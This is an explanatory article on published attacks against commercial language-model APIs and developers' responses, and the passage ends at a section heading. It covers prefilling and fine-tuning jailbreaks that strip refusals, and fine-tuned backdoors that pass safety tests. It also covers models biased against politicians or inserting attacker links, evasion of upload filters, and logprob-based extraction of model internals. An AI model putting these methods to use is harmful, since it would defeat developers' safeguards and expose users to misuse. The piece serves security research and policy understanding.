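# How AI developers restricted fine-tuning, prefilling and log-probability access after published attacks

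## What a model API exposes, and why refusals are easy to undo

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. The model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes, stay with the developer, which is why practitioners call such a model closed. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw a feature for all customers at once.

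At various times, model APIs have let customers retrain a model on their own examples, write the start of its answer, make chosen words more or less likely, and see the probabilities the model assigned to the words it returned. From 2023, researchers published attacks that used these features. Some were jailbreaks, which made a model comply with requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Others extracted information about the model itself. Developers have since restricted or withdrawn several of the features. The timing suggests they were responding to the attacks, but they also had commercial reasons, such as preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Telling these motives apart requires some knowledge of what each feature does.

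### From a request to a word

A request is a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's text interfaces, lists roles for the standing instructions from the business that built the application, the end user's questions, and the model's own replies, which are labeled "assistant". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar design. By default, Anthropic's server keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier answers.

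The server joins the messages into one text and cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The cutting is fussy. OpenAI warns customers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits, and "time" with a space before it is a different token from "time" without one. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has the logit ℓᵢ, its probability is

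$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The server draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token until the answer ends. Customers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading token in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and the output becomes more predictable. (OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 2, though its newer reasoning models do not support every setting.)

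In this loop, the model computes each new token from all the text before it, and the computation is the same whether the model generated that text or someone else inserted it.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, or logprobs, with the text. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, about -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41 in the example. Taking the logarithm of a softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the gaps between logprobs are the same as the gaps between logits. A customer who can read logprobs can therefore see the model's logits, shifted by that constant. In 2024, researchers used this to learn things about closed models that developers had kept private.

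One ordinary use of logprobs is to score and rank whole answers, which a program can do by adding up the logprobs of the tokens in each answer. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gave "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. A publisher could file the confident cases automatically and send doubtful ones to an editor. OpenAI suggests a similar check on whether a retrieved document contains the answer to a question, but cautions that a high probability measures the model's certainty and does not make the classification correct.

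### What the customer can change

Logit bias acts directly on the scores. The customer names a token and a number *b*, and the server adds *b* to that token's logit before the draw. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, writes the new probability as

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{\ell_i+b}}{e^{\ell_i+b}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\ell_j}}$$

A bias of 2 on the weakest token in the example raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.42. OpenAI accepts values from -100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban the token or force the model to choose it. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how the makers of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, used this setting to let players ban words from their stories. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer moving products from OpenAI to Google's Gemini complained that many of those products relied on the setting to ban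 words or to force a choice among fixed labels.

Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the weights. The customer uploads examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer would have liked, and the developer continues the model's training on them. In the standard form, training minimises the sum of the negative logprobs of the desired answer's tokens,

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

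where *x* is the prompt, *y* the desired answer, and π_θ the model's probability for each token given what came before. A token that the model thought unlikely contributes a large term, and so training pushes hardest there. The developer hosts the customised model, and the customer reaches it through the same API. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, output in a fixed format, and cases where the model keeps failing to follow an instruction.

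Prefilling works on the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a partial-turn prefill, the customer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* promoted this to businesses as a way to get machine-readable data without a preamble, by starting the answer with an opening brace, and to help keep a role-play on track, by starting it with a character's name in brackets. In another of the company's examples, the prefill ends at an open bracket and the model only has to supply the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

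A full-turn prefill is a complete earlier reply that the customer writes but presents as the model's. Customers send the conversation history themselves, so an API of this design can accept replies the model never wrote, and Anthropic tells customers that they may use synthetic ones. A business might write a few sample replies in its house style, or bring over a conversation that began in another system. After a full-turn prefill, the user sends a new message and the model writes its entire next answer. With a partial-turn prefill, the customer writes the start of that answer and the model continues it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls the partial-turn kind the more powerful of the two.

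### Why the first few tokens matter

Before release, developers give a model refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly alters the opening of the model's reply. That would make the features above more important for safety than if the training altered the whole reply.

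The probability a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Training can therefore make a harmful answer improbable just by making its first token improbable. The paper gives the extreme case, in which training lowers the probability of the first token to 0 but leaves the rest of the answer, given that token, at probability 1. The whole answer then has probability 0, and the model looks perfectly safe in any ordinary test. But if the first token is supplied some other way, the model will produce the rest. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

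They tested the idea on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B because the comparison requires both the finished chat model and the base model from before safety training, and Meta and Google had published the weights for both versions. The test set held 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The refusals mostly opened the same way, with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases for Llama-2's chat version and "I am unable" in 96.7% for Gemma's.

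The researchers then started the base models' answers with those openings. These models had no refusal training. Without an opening, the Llama base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 2.1% with the most effective of five refusal openings and to 16.4% with the least effective. Gemma's base model went from 85.4% to 1.0% with the best opening. A model trained on enough ordinary prose continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its visible effect just by making the opening likely.

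To see whether real safety training took this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran harmful answers through the base and chat models and compared their predictions at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. A plausible reason, they suggested, is that people who write training examples do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. And when training rewards or penalises the model's own attempts, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised.

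Controlling the opening of a response was then enough to undo the refusals. Llama-2's chat model produced harmful content at a rate near zero without a prefill, but in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% with forty tokens. The paper noted that Anthropic's prefill feature gave customers the same kind of control over a closed model.

Fine-tuning can also undo refusals. A refusal-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so when it is trained on a harmful example, those tokens contribute the largest terms to the sum above and have the most effect on the weights. When the Llama chat model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. Harmless data can also weaken refusals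 by accident, though the effect depends on the model. Fine-tuning on a standard set of dialogue summaries instead raised the Llama model's share to 23.4%, while Gemma's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

These results suggest a common cause, which the researchers tested by making the training deeper. They took 256 harmful instructions and wrote example answers that begin harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, then switch to a refusal. They trained the Llama chat model on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep it useful. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answered, before and after this training.

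| What the attacker controlled | Original chat model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The results in the top two rows are the least surprising, since the new training covered almost exactly that situation. The lower two rows are stronger evidence, because the success rates fell by half or more even though nothing in the new examples resembled those attacks. The model's general quality dropped slightly, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning still worked against the deepened model, though less well in several cases.

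For fine-tuning the authors proposed a different remedy, one available only to whoever runs the training. They multiplied the push from each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right]\right)$$

where σ is the function 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), π_aligned is the original safe model, π_θ the one in training (both given the preceding text), and β_t a constant that sets how tightly to hold position *t*. At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than the safe model did, the weight shrinks. The authors set β at 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after the fifth. If training has made a token ten times likelier, the weight is then about 0.02 in the opening and 0.89 further on, so the customer's examples can reshape the body of an answer while the opening hardly moves. On the 100 harmful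 examples this held Llama to 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Legitimate customers lost little on most tasks, although Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems came out at 37.4% where ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.7%.

### What later work found

Qi and colleagues presented the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and it prompted further research, some of which asks why the shallowness arises. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces it to the training signal. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while late tokens receive a weaker signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) contains a similar theorem. Under its assumptions, a fixed number of ordinary training steps changes the model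 mainly near the start of the answer and leaves later positions close to the base model. If that is right, more of the same training will not help much.

The shallowness seems to lie more in what the model writes than in what it represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured a model's internal activity at a copy of the marker that normally opens the model's turn, inserted partway through an answer. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer. So a signal that could stop a harmful answer is still present well after ordinary refusal training has stopped affecting the output.

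Newer training methods try to make safety training affect more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order in which a model sees its safety examples. Across three models, its average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0 on the paper's scale, against 3.3 for a standard method, and it also improved resistance to prefilling. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering. The trained models differ strongly from the base model throughout answers to harmful requests, but only slightly on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before replying, which moves most of the safety effect near that decision. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the 50 tokens on which a safe model and its base version differ most, and aims to preserve safety during fine-tuning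 by constraining them.

The 2024 result looks sound for standard refusal training, but less so for language models in general. Its numbers also come from two small models of that time. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a fixed, generic opening raised attack success on the newer Llama-3.1-8B by only four to seven percentage points, though this is a milder test than supplying the start of an actual harmful answer. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the 2024 paper, called deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

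It is harder to establish how much refusals in commercial closed models depend on the first few tokens of the answer. To compare a model with its base version position by position, outsiders would need the full probabilities of both, and they have neither. Anthropic ranks the kind of prefill that fixes the answer's first tokens as the more powerful of the two, which fits the view that refusals depend on those tokens, but this is indirect evidence.

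### What a developer can do

Deeper training does not change the API. A developer that has not used such training, or does not trust it, has to restrict the API's features instead.

A provider can screen inputs automatically. Training-data moderation checks the examples that customers upload for fine-tuning, and a safety classifier, which is a separate model, looks for harmful content in ordinary requests. Screening places little burden on honest customers, but it can only catch harm that is visible in the input. For example, the dialogue summaries that weakened Llama-2's refusals contained nothing a filter would flag.

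Checking the model's outputs avoids that difficulty, because a harmful answer is harmful whichever feature produced it. A developer can test a fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it, or run a classifier over answers as the model writes them. OpenAI offers customers an optional classifier of this kind, which scores or blocks both requests and answers. Output checks use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. They also don't prevent leaks through logprobs, because the attacker wants the probabilities returned with the text, and the text itself may be harmless.

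Developers can also limit who may use a feature, by vetting customers or by restricting it to existing users. In 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users as a step towards ending the service. It also asks businesses to attach a stable identifier to each end user, so that it can trace misuse to a person without cutting off the whole application.

A developer can also keep the feature and change what it returns. An API might report logprobs for only a few tokens, or leave the customer's logit bias out of the probabilities it reports. This suits features whose ordinary use requires less information than the attack does. For example, a program that sorts headlines may need only the top two categories, not scores for the whole vocabulary.

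Removing a feature is the surest way to stop attacks that use it, but legitimate customers lose it too. Anthropic no longer accepts partial-turn prefills from customers of Claude Opus 4.6. Businesses that started the model's answer with an opening brace to get clean data now have to use an alternative such as structured outputs, which force answers into a format the customer specifies without letting the customer write any of the answer.

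## 2023: fine-tuning opens for chat models, and a few examples undo their refusals

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to fine-tuning on August 22, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). Customers could already fine-tune the company's older GPT-3 base models, which had no refusal training. Nobody outside the company knew how well GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training would survive fine-tuning by customers.

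OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* described several benefits of fine-tuning for businesses. A customised model could answer every request in German or keep to a brand's tone of voice, and early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model. On some narrow tasks it could match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which the company promised to open to fine-tuning that autumn. Training cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, so three passes through a 100,000-token file cost $2.40.

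On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would preserve the model's safety features by passing customers' training data through its Moderation API, a general filter for harmful text, and through a second filter that used GPT-4 to look for unsafe examples. ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* reported that the company also kept data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. OpenAI announced no test of the finished model. The safety of a customised model therefore depended on the filters catching unsafe examples and on harmless examples not weakening the safety features.

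### Ten harmful examples

About six weeks later, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that neither condition held. Like any paying customer, they could upload examples and choose the number of epochs (passes through the data), while OpenAI controlled everything else. For comparison, they ran the same experiments on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published.

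To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. None of these overlapped with the harmful training examples. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share that received a 5. The first three rows of the table show results for deliberate attacks, and the last two for training on harmless data.

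| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Harmless instructions, first set | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Harmless instructions, second set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

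The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20. At OpenAI's prices, that amount bought 25,000 tokens of training, enough for ten examples of about 500 tokens each over the five epochs the researchers used. Using a hundred examples instead of ten made little difference to GPT-3.5 but more to Llama-2. The attacked models kept their ordinary abilities but mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

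These percentages measure how often answers break a usage policy. They don't measure how much the answers would help someone do real harm, which the researchers acknowledged takes expert judgement in each field. An answer can break the policy and still be useless. But the attack removed the refusals themselves, and those matter more as models gain more knowledge that could be used for harm.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 plainly harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues ran the same examples through the public Moderation API, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while their own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest harm score. The technology for catching crude attacks therefore already existed, and OpenAI had announced a filter built on GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the company had tuned its filter conservatively, which would be understandable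 for a new product, since honest customers do not want their uploads rejected. A better filter would still have had limits, because the researchers also undid most refusals with ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful and that no filter they tried flagged.

### Damage that nobody intended

The last two rows of the table cover training on harmless data, the kind any customer might use. The researchers trained each model separately on two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, which developers use to make models more helpful, for a single epoch. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose by 26 percentage points with one collection and 19 with the other. The starting rates differ because each collection comes with its own standing instructions to the model. Llama-2's rate rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on harmless material that combined images and text.

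Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals much less than a deliberate attack does, but the change may be harder to notice. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students and relies on the original model's safety training. The company's own tests would probably cover schoolwork, where nothing has gone wrong. Across the models and harmless datasets, refusals were consistently among the weaker ones for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a company that checked only a few requests on other subjects could miss the problem.

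Deliberate attacks and accidents call for different remedies. If someone uploads harmful examples, a good enough filter may find them, and the developer can then reject the job and close the account. A customer who weakens the model's refusals by accident has uploaded nothing harmful, and would probably be glad to fix the problem if told about it.

A developer can try to remedy both problems by mixing its own safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. When the researchers tried this on GPT-3.5, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which undid about three-quarters of the damage. The method worked less well when the damage was accidental. With the first harmless collection, the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Even the best of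 these results undid less than half of the increase.

Another remedy is to test the model after training and withhold it if it fails. This works well when customers weaken a model's safety by accident, since they have no reason to hide anything from the test. It is less reliable against an attacker. The researchers produced a GPT-3.5 model that looked almost as safe as the original in their standard test but still answered most harmful requests under a condition known only to its maker. OpenAI later added tests of finished models to its screening of uploads.

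Fine-tuning can still weaken refusals by accident in models newer than those of 2023, though the effect varies considerably between models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences on newer open models under common conditions and found that entirely harmless training examples could have this effect. They also found that a defence designed for one stage, such as before or during training, rarely worked against attacks at another. This supports using several safeguards together, although tests on open models do not measure how well any closed service protects its customers.

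### GPT-4 turned out no harder

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, a stronger model with more careful safety training, would keep its refusals better after fine-tuning. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of refusal training that rewards answers people prefer and penalises harmful ones. The study was part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, in which outsiders attack a system so that its maker can find the weaknesses. Again, the researchers could do little more than upload examples and set the number of epochs.

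Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and then gave it 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original model had answered four of them (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model answered 56 (94.9%). The original model's four answers were mild, such as an article promoting gambling and some tax advice, and the researchers thought three of them might not have broken the terms at all. The increase is too large to be explained by the test's limitations. The test was small, and one of the authors labelled the answers, though without knowing which model had written each one. An answer also counted as a success if it gave the information along with a warning.

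The researchers estimated that the whole process would cost under $245, including about $180 for preparing and checking the examples. The remaining $63, for training, was a guess. OpenAI had not yet made GPT-4 fine-tuning generally available, so the researchers assumed a price 30 times that of GPT-3.5.

The fine-tuned model was nearly as capable as the original GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.3%, compared with 82.0% for the original and 69.0% for GPT-3.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 37% to 35%. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could therefore get a more capable one by fine-tuning a strong closed model through its API than by using a weaker model, open or closed.

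In December 2023, the safety research organisation FAR AI published further attacks on GPT-4 in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported that fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove core safeguards. In the strongest accidental case, two rounds of training on harmless material produced a model that answered 81% of a standard set of harmful requests, though some of the requests also had to be reworded. Qi and colleagues had measured 31.8% for GPT-3.5, but with different test sets, training and prompting, so the higher figure does not show that GPT-4 was more fragile.

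FAR AI also tested harms that don't depend on a user asking for anything forbidden. Training GPT-4 on 15 biased examples was enough to bias its answers to neutral questions against a chosen politician. After training on 35 examples, the model put a link to an attacker's website into its code in two of three test answers. After training on 10 examples of disclosing email addresses, it gave the correct address for at least 10 of 20 AI researchers who did not appear in the training data. These samples are tiny. In the first two cases, the victim is an ordinary user of someone else's application, who cannot know what the business behind it did to the model. A test that only counts refusals of harmful requests would miss such changes.

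### Why so little data is enough

Qi and colleagues estimated that developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe, yet ten could undo the work. With Llama-2, the ten-example attack updated the weights only five times, once per epoch.

A few examples are enough partly because the attack teaches the model very little. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a later policy brief by some of the same researchers (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), points out that the attacked models also answered kinds of harmful request that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Ten examples could not have taught GPT-3.5 to write malware. It had learned how to from its original training data, and refusal training had only discouraged it from answering.

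The arithmetic of training also favours the attacker, because fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens that the model thought unlikely. How hard it pushes on a token's own logit depends on the slope of that token's negative logprob:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_i)}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i - 1$$

If a refusal-trained model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001, the slope of the training loss with respect to that word's logit is -0.999, close to its maximum size. For a routine word in the middle of a sentence, which the model already expects with a probability of 0.9, the slope is only -0.1. Training therefore pushes about ten times as hard on the logit of the word that separates complying from refusing. The 2024 work on shallow alignment found that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a change there can be enough to undo them.

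Ten examples affect requests on hundreds of other subjects, plausibly because the examples have little in common except that the model complies. Each example trains the model on a different subject, but they all train it to comply, and that effect adds up.

The problem may be worse in larger models. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI and a co-author of its study, argued in *Exploitable by Default*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that larger models generally need fewer examples to learn both good and bad behavior. The ten-example results are consistent with this, since GPT-3.5 reached 88.8% and the small Llama model 50.0%. But OpenAI and Meta trained their models differently, so size is only one possible explanation.

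The effect of harmless data needs a separate explanation, because nothing in the data rewards answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested two. The model may forget part of its earlier training when it learns something new, a well-known problem with neural networks. Or the two aims of safety training, being helpful and avoiding harm, may conflict, so that further training in one weakens the other. Gleave thought both happened in FAR AI's experiments. Models trained to answer innocent questions became more likely to answer any question, and models trained on ordinary prose moved back towards their state before safety training. Neither study separated the two causes, although the remedy depends on which is at work. Occasional reminders of the safety training should help a model that has forgotten it, but would do less for one that has learned to put helpfulness first.

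### What the researchers told OpenAI

Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publishing. They warned readers that the company might add safeguards in response, which could prevent others from repeating the experiments, but they considered this acceptable for the sake of a safer service. They also planned to release their code but withhold some of the data needed for the attack. Their paper mentions continuing discussions with OpenAI, but no specific change by the company.

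The GPT-4 study did lead to a new safeguard. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI introduced a set of mitigations after they reported their findings. When they ran their method again, OpenAI was filtering out certain harmful prompts, but their own training examples still got through. This is the researchers' account, but they were working with OpenAI at the time, and it is stronger evidence that the attack prompted the safeguard than timing alone would be. A commercial motive is also an unlikely explanation, because stricter filtering costs money, annoys some customers and does not stop a rival from copying the model. The same reasoning does not apply to the original filters, which OpenAI announced before either paper came out.

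The first fix was, unsurprisingly, partial. OpenAI could change its filters quickly, but they only dealt with the training data, and the model's refusals remained fragile. Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution that researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually give the maker a few weeks or months to repair it before publishing. A flaw in how a model learns could take years to fix, because it may require retraining or research that nobody has done yet. Researchers must then choose between alerting attackers by publishing early and leaving customers and other researchers unaware of the flaw.

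### Whether secret weights make a model safe

These results came out during an argument about open models. Some policymakers wanted to restrict the release of weights, such as through export controls, because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. Closed models looked safer by comparison. Peter Henderson, a co-author of the October study, replied in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2023) that what matters is how a developer lets people use a model. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 had lost their refusals for similar cost and effort, although only Llama-2's weights were public.

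The January 2024 policy brief applied this to regulation. OpenAI had maintained that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk as long as their providers took reasonable precautions, and a US legislative proposal relied on licences and testing before release. But if customers can change a model after its release for 20 cents, the earlier test results may not apply to what they deploy. Henderson and colleagues concluded that closed models with fine-tuning were "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than the debate assumed, and that policymakers should pay more attention to how people use models and less to whether the weights are public.

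Defenders of closed models reasonably reply that a developer that hosts its model can screen the training data, keep logs and ban anyone who misuses it, while Meta can do none of this for a copy of Llama-2 on someone else's computer. The experiments of 2023 can be used to test each claim.

Screening failed, at least at first, since OpenAI's filters passed all 100 of the harmful examples. This was partly due to the filters' settings, which a company can change, but every filter makes mistakes, and that is harder to fix. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples, a customer with 2,000 of them would trigger it about 20 times, so a developer cannot reject every file that contains a flagged example. Gleave said that OpenAI's filter caught one of FAR AI's small sets of biased examples, but that his team found a way to get it accepted. He expected better filters to make attacks harder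 but not impossible. Filtering also requires the developer to inspect its customers' data, which may include trade secrets or personal information.

Logging is more useful because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad file in advance. If a fine-tuned model starts producing fraud or malware, the developer can find out from the logs and switch it off. How much this helps depends on how much harm a single answer can do. Political misinformation has to reach many people, so catching the operator after a week may prevent most of the damage. Gleave's counterexample was help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, where the attacker already has the information by the time anyone reads the log.

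Banning users has the same weakness, and it deters only people who would struggle to get a new account. When the attack costs 20 cents, the developer's identity checks matter more than the price.

The brief was right that keeping weights secret did not protect the refusals, but it went too far in saying that customisable closed models carried "the same risks" as open ones. After hearing from Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI could tighten its filters for every customer, which Meta could not have done for copies of Llama-2 that people had already downloaded. The researchers partly acknowledged this difference, writing in their 2023 paper that closed services have far more control over training and in the brief that closed models may prove easier to protect in future. However, the closed models were also more capable, so the loss of their refusals could do more harm.

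Screening, logging and banning are meant to catch deliberate misuse, so they would not help the company with the tutoring app. Its data is clean, its account is in good standing, and the logs may show nothing unusual until a student asks for something the original model would have refused. The brief's first recommendation was for developers to tell customers like this one that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

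## Log-probabilities: the March 2024 changes and what APIs return now

The fine-tuning attacks exposed a weakness in how models learn, which OpenAI could not repair quickly. In December 2023, another group of researchers told OpenAI and Google about a weakness in two API settings, logprobs and logit bias. This was easier to deal with because the companies could change what their APIs returned without retraining their models. OpenAI's change took effect in early March 2024, shortly after Google's.

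Logprobs can reveal facts about a model that its developer keeps private, and they can help someone improve a jailbreak by showing how close a failed attempt came to working. The 2024 changes addressed the first risk and affected the second only as a side effect.

### Why logprobs reveal a model's size

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety, and Google withheld the same details about PaLM-2. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could work out some of these details through the API. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI.

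Their attack relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, its hidden state, and *d* is known as the model's width. To get the logits, the model multiplies the hidden state **h** by a fixed table of weights *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell} = W\mathbf{h}$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first Llama models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths of several thousand, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The model therefore computes a long list of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, which limits the combinations of logits it can produce.

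Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one, and the three weights in *W* are 2, 1 and 0. A prompt that gives a hidden state of 1 produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, and a prompt that gives a hidden state of 3 produces 6, 3 and 0. No prompt can produce 1, 2 and 0, because every list of logits is a multiple of the weights. Someone who saw only the logits for a few prompts would notice that each list was a multiple of the first, and could conclude that the width was one.

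A model with a width of 2,048 can produce at most 2,048 independent lists, and any further list is a weighted sum of those. An attacker can therefore find the width by collecting more lists than it could plausibly be and counting how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count less clear because every list looks slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looked for the point where the contributions suddenly drop to almost nothing.

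The researchers first checked the method on six open models whose widths they knew. It was correct to within one for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2 model it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The same calculation also recovers the table *W*, but multiplied by an unknown *d*-by-*d* table. The attack works only on this last layer. Earlier layers contain steps that are not simple multiplication, and the researchers saw no obvious way to get past them.

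### What the researchers recovered

OpenAI let the team attack five of its models and later confirmed that every width they found was exactly right. It asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The team extracted the whole last layer only from the two oldest models, so the other costs in the fourth column are estimates.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer | Error in the extracted weights |
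|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | – |

The error is the typical difference between an extracted weight and the true one, after the researchers used the true weights to undo the scrambling. In their tests on open models, randomly chosen weights were off by about 0.02, roughly 40 times the error for ada.

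These results are precise, but they would not let a rival rebuild the model. Width tends to rise with parameter count, so it gives a rough idea of how large a model is and what it costs to run. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the last layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. They also left open whether this kind of theft was a greater threat than distillation, which any customer could already attempt using ordinary text. They were more concerned that this was the first time anyone had extracted such precise information from a deployed language model, and that later attacks might extract more.

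### The same discovery, put to a different use

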